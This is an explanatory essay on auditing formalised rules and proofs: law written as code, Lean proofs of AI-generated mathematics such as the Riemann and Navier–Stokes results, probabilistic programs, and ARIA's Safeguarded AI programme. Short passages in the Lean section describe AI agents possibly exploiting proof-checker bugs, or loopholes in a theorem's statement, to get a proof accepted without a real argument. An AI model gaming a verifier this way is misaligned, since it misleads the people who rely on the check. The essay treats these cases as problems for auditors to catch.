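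Kowalski and colleagues describe a similar effect in their version of Italian citizenship law. A person born in Italy is a citizen if every parent is stateless, unknown or unable to pass on a citizenship. If nobody enters any parents, no parent can fail the condition, so the program grants citizenship. They consider this compatible with the law, which provides for unknown parents. But a clerk who forgot to enter the parents would get the same result, and Kuhn's participants misjudged this kind of logic.

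Catala, a language designed with lawyers' help, treats exceptions differently. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, use a section of US tax law as their main example. People who sell their home may exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and certain married couples may exclude up to $500,000. Slightly simplified, the limit looks like this in Catala:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

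exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The general definition stays unchanged, and the exception overrides it when the exception's condition holds. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. If two definitions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, so an unforeseen conflict becomes visible when a case triggers it. Each piece of code stands directly below the paragraph of law it implements, which makes the two easier to compare.

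Anyone writing a rule in either language has to settle its ambiguities. The tax exclusion requires that the taxpayer "owned and used" the home for two of the last five years. Suppose someone rents a house and lives there for two years, then buys it, moves out, and sells it two years later. She has used it for two years and owned it for two, but never both at once. The Catala and Logical English versions both let her exclude the gain. A programmer could just as easily have required her to own and use the house at the same time, and a reviewer who hadn't noticed the ambiguity would probably have accepted either version.

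### Standards for legal texts, and public use

Two open standards cover parts of this work. Akoma Ntoso is an XML format for parliamentary, legislative and judicial documents. It marks which words form an article, a paragraph or a reference to another law, so a program can find and link them. LegalRuleML represents the rules themselves, including whether a rule creates an obligation or a permission and which rule overrides which. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) notes that such standards don't cover inference. Other researchers, for example, had to translate LegalRuleML into a logic that reasoning software could process before they could draw conclusions from it. The standards can help an auditor trace a formal rule to its source, but they don't establish that the rule means the same as the source.

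Public bodies have long run laws as code, often in notations that few people can read. The French tax authority calculates income tax with a program in M, a language it created in 1990. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the program has about 80,000 lines of M, and only a handful of experts can audit it. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a project, then still under way, to replace the program with something more modern. Researchers reconstructed how M works, gave it a formal semantics and developed a cleaner successor, M++, with a compiler for both.

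Formalising a law a second time can reveal errors in the first version, as it did for French family benefits. The Catala team translated 27 articles of the social security code and some executive orders into about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Their results matched those of the official online simulator in every case they could compare. They then read the simulator's source code and found an error their cases had missed: it applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The maintainers of OpenFisca, the project behind the code, corrected the error after the team reported it.

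People in the Netherlands have written executable decision models by hand for the Environment and Planning Act. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) pairs these with the legal text to study how well language models can draft decision models. Merigoux and colleagues observed in 2021 that logic programming had never caught on in the large organisations that manage legal software, partly because translating law into code is hard and partly because lawyers and programmers work largely apart. By their own estimate, formalising about 15% of one section took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers.

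### Drafts by a language model, corrections by an expert

Language models can now write the first draft of a law as code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python. Nearly all of the code compiled, and the paper also reports high correctness scores. The correctness scores matter more, because code that misstates the law can still compile, just as a proof checker can accept a proof of a wrongly formalised theorem.

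*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* examines what goes wrong when Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is written as code. The article lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. PROLEG is a relative of Prolog that Ken Satoh and colleagues first developed for Japanese civil law. It keeps exceptions separate from general rules, which Satoh considers easier for lawyers than putting negative conditions inside each rule.

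The researchers gave a customised ChatGPT-5 a single fixed prompt with five stages. The model collected related articles and explanatory recitals, combined them into one detailed rule, rewrote that as if-then rules and then produced code in Prolog, which is more familiar to language models than PROLEG. Legal experts compared the if-then rules with the law and a professional commentary, PROLEG specialists checked the code, and another team wrote test cases. In one test case, a bank that collected a customer's data with consent wants to keep using it for marketing after the customer withdraws that consent. The program concludes that this is unlawful and shows in a diagram which conditions succeeded and which failed.

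The experts found errors that a quick reading could easily miss:

| In the law | In the model's draft | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a service conditional on unnecessary consent is one reason to doubt that the consent is free | Such consent is not free | A matter of degree became a strict rule |
| Processing before a contract must serve steps that the person requested | A sub-rule mentions only necessity | The request disappeared |
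| A legal obligation must come from EU or member state law | A sub-rule adds the words "without an EU legal mandate" | The model invented a qualification |
| Processing may protect "vital interests" | Only interests essential for life or physical integrity count | The scope became narrower |

The model also omitted part of the rule on consent. It included the requirements that people give consent freely and can withdraw it, but not the requirement that the request be in clear language and distinguishable from other matters. A program built on that draft could accept consent requested in small print. In the rule on contracts, the model added a duty to follow the GDPR's general principles. That duty applies to all processing, so stating it only in one rule wrongly suggests that the others are exempt.

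The study, presented as a proof of concept, covers one model configuration and one article and doesn't count the errors, so it doesn't show how often drafts go wrong. The model also found slightly different related provisions on repeated runs. The experts' corrections show that review can catch serious mistakes, but nobody planted known errors to measure how many the experts missed.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog. To make the result easier to review, the model first describes the traffic scene in plain language, and later adds a short paragraph that links the rule to its code. This should help a reviewer spot a misunderstanding. But the same model writes the explanation and the code, so an exception it overlooks may well be missing from both.

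### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon offers a commercial version of this approach, called Automated Reasoning checks, in Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI for finance, describes the method. A language model translates a policy document into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, which are programs that check whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Each rule is also written in natural language, so a policy owner can review it without reading the logic.

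This describes how the product is supposed to work, not how often its rules match the document. An independent test would have to start with policies that experts had formalised separately, then count the rules the service got wrong and the exceptions it left out. The vendor's accuracy figures on its own examples wouldn't replace such a test, because policies differ greatly in how vague they are.

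In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) study policies that determine who may access what in a cloud system. They found that language models explain such policies fluently but don't reason about them precisely enough to be trusted. Their tool first derives an exact description of the permitted requests. A language model then simplifies it, and a program measures how closely the simple version matches the exact one. If the match is too poor, the reader gets the exact description instead. An auditor of Amazon's rules would benefit from a similar check between each formula and its English counterpart.

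*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a related system that reviews contracts against an organisation's policies, though the results again come from the system's own designers. When a language model made the decisions, replacing vague policy wording with more explicit conditions raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. In the full system, a program applies formal rules to evidence from the contract, and 97% of its decisions were identical in all ten runs. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from making the policies precise in the first place. Consistency is also useful, but a system whose rules omit an exception will repeat the same mistake whenever that exception applies.

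### Finding what is missing

The Catala team tested whether lawyers can audit their code. They planted an error in it by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". Eighteen law students without programming experience heard an introduction, read the first paragraph of the tax section and then had ten minutes with the code. After a further 15 minutes of questions and answers with the language's designers, most reacted well to the code. Seven students said they could certify that it did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the error.

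Five of the seven students would have approved a wrong program, which is a poor result if the purpose is certification, though Merigoux and colleagues call it very encouraging after a two-hour session. The students were French and didn't know US tax law, and the designers say the study lacks scientific rigour. Lawyers who knew the statute would probably do better. But the students had an easier task than most auditors, because the error was only a few lines below the words it contradicted.

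People review rules much more accurately when they can see the rules' consequences. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, summaries of the requests a policy allows raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, apply the same idea to law. They had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law and then searched for cases on which the versions disagree. Suppose the library refuses members who "have an overdue book or owe a fine and have no exemption". Write o for an overdue book, f for a fine and e for an exemption. One model might apply the exemption only to fines, another to both:

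```
Version A refuses if:   o ∨ (f ∧ ¬e)
Version B refuses if:   (o ∨ f) ∧ ¬e
They disagree if:       o ∧ e
```

A solver finds the last line automatically, and a language model turns it into a story with a question: "Carla has an overdue book, and the library has given her an exemption. May she borrow?" The committee can answer without reading any logic, and the answer shows which version has the wrong scope.

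In the study, versions with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases, so comparing their structures is not enough to find the disagreements. The nine models split roughly evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to categorise people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators disagree about this too. A reviewer who saw only one model's version would not have known that the rule could be read another way.

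The method relies on a language model to decide which conditions in two versions mean the same, and Vernie and Grabmair couldn't measure how often it was right. If all nine versions leave out the same exception, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The exception may not even be in the statute. Borges and colleagues, writing about German traffic law, point out that courts add unwritten rules that close gaps and resolve contradictions in the written ones. An auditor who compares the code only with the statute won't notice if those rules are missing from the code.

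## Lean: proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a language for proving that a statement holds in every case, whereas a program in Catala or Logical English applies a rule to one case at a time. A computer can check a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust its author. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

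AI systems now write much of the Lean code behind new results. The largest example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

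### A short proof

The sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the definition, the statement and the proof could look like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

In the definition, n is even if n = 2 × k for some k. The theorem is that if two natural numbers m and n are both even, then m + n is even. The names hm and hn refer to the assumptions that m is even and that n is even.

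The proof starts after the word "by". Since m is even, there is a number whose double is m, and the first "obtain" line names it a. It also names the equation m = 2 × a, so later steps can use it. The second line does the same for n. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. To show this, the command "rw" rewrites m as 2 × a and n as 2 × b, then multiplies out 2 × (a + b). Both sides of the equation are now 2 × a + 2 × b.

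Lean turns these commands into a longer, more explicit proof, which is a program. This works because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches statements with types (the kinds of data a program handles) and proofs with programs. Our proof is a program that takes evidence that m and n are even and returns evidence that their sum is even. Checking the proof means checking that the program has the type that matches the statement.

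### Why the author doesn't matter

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs. Commands such as "rw" are more complicated and may contain bugs, but if one produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check, so that people have to trust only that program.

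Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes a hypothetical mathematician who receives a proof from a stranger by post. If the proof were in ordinary language, the mathematician might need hours to tell whether it was brilliant or nonsense. If it were written in a proof language, a proof assistant could check the logic. A proof assistant can check a language model's proof in the same way, however unreliable the model is.

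The kernel can have bugs too. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through, but that in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

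The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. A public collection now includes 36 checkers. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

### Two minus three

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem says what its author meant. Subtraction is a good example. Lean accepts this line:

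```
example : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

Here "rfl" makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. Lean treats 2 and 3 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) unless told otherwise. Subtracting one natural number from another has to return a natural number, so Lean's designers chose to return 0 whenever the second number is larger. This lets people write a difference without first proving that it isn't negative, but it changes which theorems are true. For example, a − b = 0 implies a = b in school arithmetic, but not for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 = 0.

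Suppose the library charges 10 cents for each day a book is late, and the committee wants to be sure that no member gets a negative fine for returning a book early. A programmer numbers the days of the year and writes:

```
def fine (due returned : Nat) : Nat := 10 * (returned - due)

theorem fine_never_negative (due returned : Nat) :
    0 ≤ fine due returned := Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts the proof, but the theorem is true only because no natural number is negative. It would still be true if the formula charged people for returning books early, so the committee would be wrong to conclude from it that the formula is safe. If the software at the desk uses ordinary integers and Ana returns a book on day 97 that was due on day 100, the software computes a fine of −30 cents and pays her 30 cents.

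The programmer could have avoided this by stating the theorem about integers. The theorem would then be false, and the failed attempt to prove it would reveal the problem. If a language model searches only for a proof that the kernel accepts, nothing favors the harder version, because a proof that exploits an accidental loophole in the statement works as well as a real argument.

### What a person still has to read

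An auditor of a Lean proof has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it depends on, and the list of axioms (the claims that the proof assumes without proving), but not the proof itself. The parts they have to read are often a tiny fraction of the code.

The definitions matter because a theorem with a familiar name can be about something else. In 2025, Mauro González announced in *MENTA v6*, a post on the Lean community's chat forum, that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. He described it as "verified without sorry", meaning that no step was missing, since "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Another member replied by quoting a comment from the code that labelled the definition of the zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about, as a stub. Even a complete proof about a placeholder function doesn't prove anything about the real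 one. González doesn't say in the post whether he used AI, but a model could make the same mistake.

Axioms matter because an author can add one that assumes the result. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any "sorry" in the code it relies on. Most of Mathlib needs no axioms beyond three standard ones, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

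The checks on Alpöge's proof are an example of a careful audit. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement in Mathlib | A statement that means something else |
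| The Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte | An altered definition, for example of the zeta function |
| Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of a different theorem |
| The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms | A hidden assumption |
| Several checkers accept the exported proof | An invalid step, or a bug in one checker |

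Only the first check depended on human judgement, and people had done most of that work beforehand. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the AI-assisted proof. Alpöge therefore didn't choose the wording of the theorem he proved. Sutherland also tested whether known equivalents of the hypothesis follow from it in Lean, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). If the formal statement had been subtly wrong, some of these tests would probably have failed.

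Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that helped write the proof. The checkers themselves are ordinary programs, so this is less worrying than if the model had checked the proof. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported file.

### Mathlib and open development

Without Mathlib, an auditor of the Riemann proof would have had to start with the definition of a complex number. Thousands of projects share Mathlib's definitions, so people notice when a definition behaves oddly, and each new theorem that uses one is a small test of it. Lean has no standards body comparable to W3C, but its source code is open and outsiders have written independent checkers, so an auditor doesn't depend on one organisation's software.

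The kernel also helps open projects divide up work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a long-running effort around the prime number theorem, which says how primes become rarer as numbers grow. A "blueprint" showed every statement in the proof and which statements it depended on, and software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could pick a statement and prove it. The kernel checked each volunteer's reasoning, so the organisers could concentrate on getting the blueprint's statements right.

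According to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, the Lean developer Kim Morrison launched Palomar in the summer of 2026. Palomar is a public registry of mathematics verified in Lean. A registry is useful because a reader who doesn't know Lean can't easily tell whether a file that compiles proves the theorem in its title.

Companies don't always publish enough for outsiders to audit a proof. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it.

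### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. A typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

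At the release, 127 of the solved problems came with code that a computer could check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

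OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two built on it. It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a claim, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean.

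Later reviews were mixed. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the texts he read cited other people's work better.

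Bauerschmidt's reaction is reasonable for a manuscript in English, because reading it carefully may take a specialist weeks. With a Lean proof, a computer can check the argument first, and the specialist can then decide whether the result is worth understanding. The proof doesn't show that the result is new or important. It also can't show how reliable the model is in general, because OpenAI hasn't published which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has called on the company to do so.

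### From English into Lean

Most readers will read the English manuscript and take the Lean file as a guarantee that it is correct. That guarantee holds only if the two match. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two versions of the task. In the easier version, somebody has already formalised the theorem correctly, and the AI system uses an English proof as a guide to produce any Lean proof that compiles. In the harder version, the system has to preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

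They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a simple example of the easier task. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, but the English proof they supplied was wrong:

```
English proof:   x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²
Correct:         x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the first factorisation gives −1, so it is wrong. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation instead. Somebody who saw only that the code compiled would have concluded that the English proof was right. The wrong sign in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript could go unnoticed in the same way if a model corrected it in the Lean version but not in the English one.

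The same thing can happen in research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down in finite time. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two, partly by hand and partly with GPT-6 Astra, and found that one of the paper's estimates differs from the closest Lean theorem:

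```
Paper:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ in C^m  ≤  constant × ‖F‖ in C^(m+4)
Lean:    ‖N⁻¹F‖ in C^m  ≤  constant × ‖F‖ in C^(m+5)
```

The size of a function "in C^m" depends on the function and its derivatives up to order m. The operation N⁻¹ turns F into another function, and both lines bound the size of the result. The paper's bound requires control of four more derivatives of F than of the result, while the Lean theorem's requires five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, so the kernel has not confirmed the paper's estimate. In a second example, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the method of proof.

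In this documented case, an AI system proved something other than what the accompanying text claims, though the mismatch is in intermediate steps and not in the main theorem. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can probably ignore the mismatch, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate in new work shouldn't rely on the Lean proof for it.

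Accuracy figures for autoformalisation depend heavily on whether they count translations that compile or translations that are faithful to the original. A program can do the first count, but only people who read both versions closely can do the second. Bastounis and colleagues describe such checking as "delicate and highly time consuming", even for two examples. So a compile rate can be close to 100% while the rate of faithful translation is unknown, much as GPT-4o's Python versions of data-breach laws could run without stating the law correctly. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the second translation.

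Bastounis and colleagues also argue mathematically that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. They show that this is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can solve in general. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator, but we can't infer from it how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers.

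### How the model found the proof

Even a faithful Lean proof needn't resemble the reasoning that led to it. In the proof about even numbers, we could replace the rewriting steps with "omega", a command that solves simple arithmetic problems automatically. The kernel would accept either version, but neither would show which one the author tried first or how many attempts failed.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of the process, in which the model first found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and only then did it formalise each argument in Lean. OpenAI separately released the model's narration of its thinking. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports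 that the model took about 88 hours to find a solution for Navier–Stokes and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Lean's kernel checked the formalised proofs and had no access to the process that found the arguments.

This matters less for a mathematical result than for a decision about a person. If the library's model turns Ana away, she can reasonably ask what the decision was based on, but a theorem is true regardless of how anybody found it. Mathematicians still want to know which ideas made a proof work, because they hope to use them elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

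The Riemann proof is an extreme case. One of the checkers took about 28 minutes to accept it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cited Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understood the proof.

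## Models of the world written as probabilistic programs

A Lean theorem has to hold in every case, but people often have to act without being certain of the facts. When a burglar alarm sounds, there may or may not be a burglar. A probabilistic program is a readable text that states what can happen, how likely it is, what causes what, and what somebody has observed. A procedure that works for any such program then uses the observations to compute how likely the unobserved possibilities are.

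### A burglar alarm

Suppose the chance of a burglary on a given night is 0.01. The alarm sounds with chance 0.9 if there is a burglary and 0.05 if there isn't. Tonight it sounded. In a simplified notation, the program looks like this:

```
burglary = flip(0.01)
alarm    = flip(0.9) if burglary else flip(0.05)

observe(alarm)
return burglary
```

Here "flip(0.01)" is a coin toss that comes up true once in a hundred times. The second line tosses one of two coins, depending on whether there is a burglary. The word "observe" limits the model to nights when the alarm sounds, and the last line is a query for how often there is a burglary on those nights.

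The simplest way to compute the answer is to run the first two lines many times and throw away the runs in which the alarm stays silent. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 burglaries, and the alarm sounds in 90 of them. It also sounds in about 495 of the 9,900 runs without a burglary. That leaves 585 runs with an alarm, of which 90 have a burglary, or about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

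```
P(burglary | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15
```

Suppose an auditor thinks a 0.05 chance of a false alarm is too high for a modern alarm. She changes it to 0.01, runs the program again and gets about 0.48. She and the author now know that they disagree about the false-alarm rate, and they can check the alarm's log to see who is right. She couldn't have done this if a language model had just written "this is probably a false alarm", because there would have been no number to change.

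She can also find out which assumptions are worth arguing about:

| Change to the program | Chance of a burglary after an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| False alarms: 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Alarm always detects a burglary: 1 instead of 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Burglaries: 0.0003 a night instead of 0.01 | 0.005 |

The 0.01 chance of a burglary each night matters a lot, and it looks doubtful because it implies three or four burglaries a year. A chance of 0.0003 would mean about one every nine years. Whether the alarm detects 90% or 100% of burglaries hardly matters.

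A probabilistic program has a formal semantics, since it assigns a definite probability to every possible outcome. It is also faithful in the limited sense that the computer runs the text itself, so the written assumptions are the ones that produced the number. But for large programs the computation usually has to be approximate. The sampling method above discards about 94% of its runs, and if the observation were much rarer, hardly any would remain. An auditor therefore also has to check how accurate the computation was.

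### From English to a program

Most people can't write probabilistic programs. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong et al., 2023) proposes that a language model translate English into what the paper calls a probabilistic language of thought, and that a separate inference procedure do the reasoning. In one example, a program describes a tug-of-war tournament in which each player has a strength but may be lazy in some matches, and the team that pulls harder wins. The language model translates a sentence about who won a match into an observation, and a question about who is stronger into a query.

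This division of labour helps an auditor because she can read and rerun the program that produces the conclusion. The translation can still be wrong, as with laws that a model turns into code. The 0.9 in our program means "Nine out of ten burglaries set off the alarm." "Nine out of ten alarms are burglaries" sounds similar but gives the probability of a burglary after an alarm, which the program is meant to calculate. If a model also translates this second sentence as flip(0.9), the program runs without an error and returns 0.15, although the speaker said 0.9. Comparing the answer with the original sentence reveals the mistake here, but this is harder when a program has hundreds of lines.

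English also leaves out numbers that the program needs. If a householder says that the alarm "sometimes goes off for no reason", the model has to choose a probability for "sometimes". Both 0.05 and 0.01 seem reasonable, but they lead to answers of 0.15 and 0.48 respectively. The program should record which numbers came from the householder and which the model supplied.

### World model, specification and verifier

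If people can write down how the world works, they can also try to prove that an AI system will behave safely in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as the infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. They also argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

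Suppose a device calls the police whenever our alarm sounds. The alarm program is the world model, and the specification has two requirements:

```
Unreported burglary, per night:   at most 0.002
False call, per night:            at most 0.05
```

The chance of an unreported burglary is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance of a false call is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The device meets both requirements, but the second permits about 18 false calls a year, which the police may find intolerable even if the householder doesn't. Someone therefore has to review the specification as well as the world model, and someone who bears the risk may judge the specification differently from the person who wrote it.

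A neural network that controls a power grid is too complicated for this kind of arithmetic. The verifier would instead check a certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes this as a compact mathematical object that implies the property and takes much less computation to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If the number always falls until the system reaches a safe resting point, the system must end up there. An AI system can search for such a function by any method, and a small program can check it, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof from an unreliable author.

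The certificate concerns what the device does, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the network reasons or whether its explanations are faithful. She does need to know that the certificate belongs to the installed network and that the world model is right. The proof is valid only for a world in which burglars leave the alarm's cable alone. If half of all burglars cut it first, the chance of an unreported burglary rises from 0.001 to 0.0055, well above the limit.

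### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to build the languages and tools for this approach since mid-2024. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should reach users only through "gatekeepers" that can verify their safety.

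ARIA has since given up much of that plan. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the required abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications such as energy networks. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in her programme thesis of May 2026 that the plan also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

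The programme now concentrates on general tools and on cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Software is an easier place to start because a specification can often refer to the program alone. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The proof doesn't depend on an estimate of how people behave. The new focus therefore makes success more likely, but we may learn little from the cybersecurity projects about whether people can review a model of a hospital or a power grid.

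Work on broader models continues, and by June 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects meant to contribute to one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. ARIA says teams of people will write in these languages first, and AI systems later. Ammann wants a foundation for uncertain knowledge similar to the relational model of 1970, on which people built SQL databases, but she expects AI agents to use it more heavily than people do.

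One candidate is a kind of Petri net, which the programme's researchers introduced in an ARIA SgAI Notebook post of September 2026. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. In the simplest example, a token moves from "red" to "green" and back in a pedestrian traffic light. The extended version adds several features, including these:

- Tokens carry data, such as a product's expiry date, and a transition can depend on it. For example, a warehouse might ship only products that will last another year.
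- Transitions happen after random delays, and if several are possible, the one with the shortest delay happens first. A van's chance of breaking down can depend on its age and its last service.
- Data can change continuously while a token waits, as when stored food loses freshness.

The random delays make such a diagram a probabilistic program in graphical form, and a reader can change its assumptions in the same way. If a van breaks down on average once every 100 days of use and a repair takes two days, the van is out of service about 2% of the time. A manager who thinks repairs take ten days can change that number and get about 9%.

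Other teams are building parts of the surrounding system. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes a shared platform with version control, where the programme's modelling and simulation tools can work together. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. Together, these parts seem unlikely to achieve the original vision. In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, Ink & Switch calls failure to achieve all of the programme's ambitious goals "the likely outcome", but expects to deliver useful open-source components anyway.

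### CatColab

People can already try one of the tools, CatColab, in a web browser. It lets several people build a formal model together and comes from the Topos Institute, a research organisation that applies abstract mathematics. The institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced a first, very early version that October, and version 0.6 followed in June 2026.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes the January release, which added Petri nets and three ways to analyse them. A user can simulate average quantities with differential equations, simulate individual random events, or check whether the system can reach a certain state from a given start. The random simulation was CatColab's first analysis that involved chance. Users can also put ordinary text and links next to the formal parts to show readers why they included an assumption.

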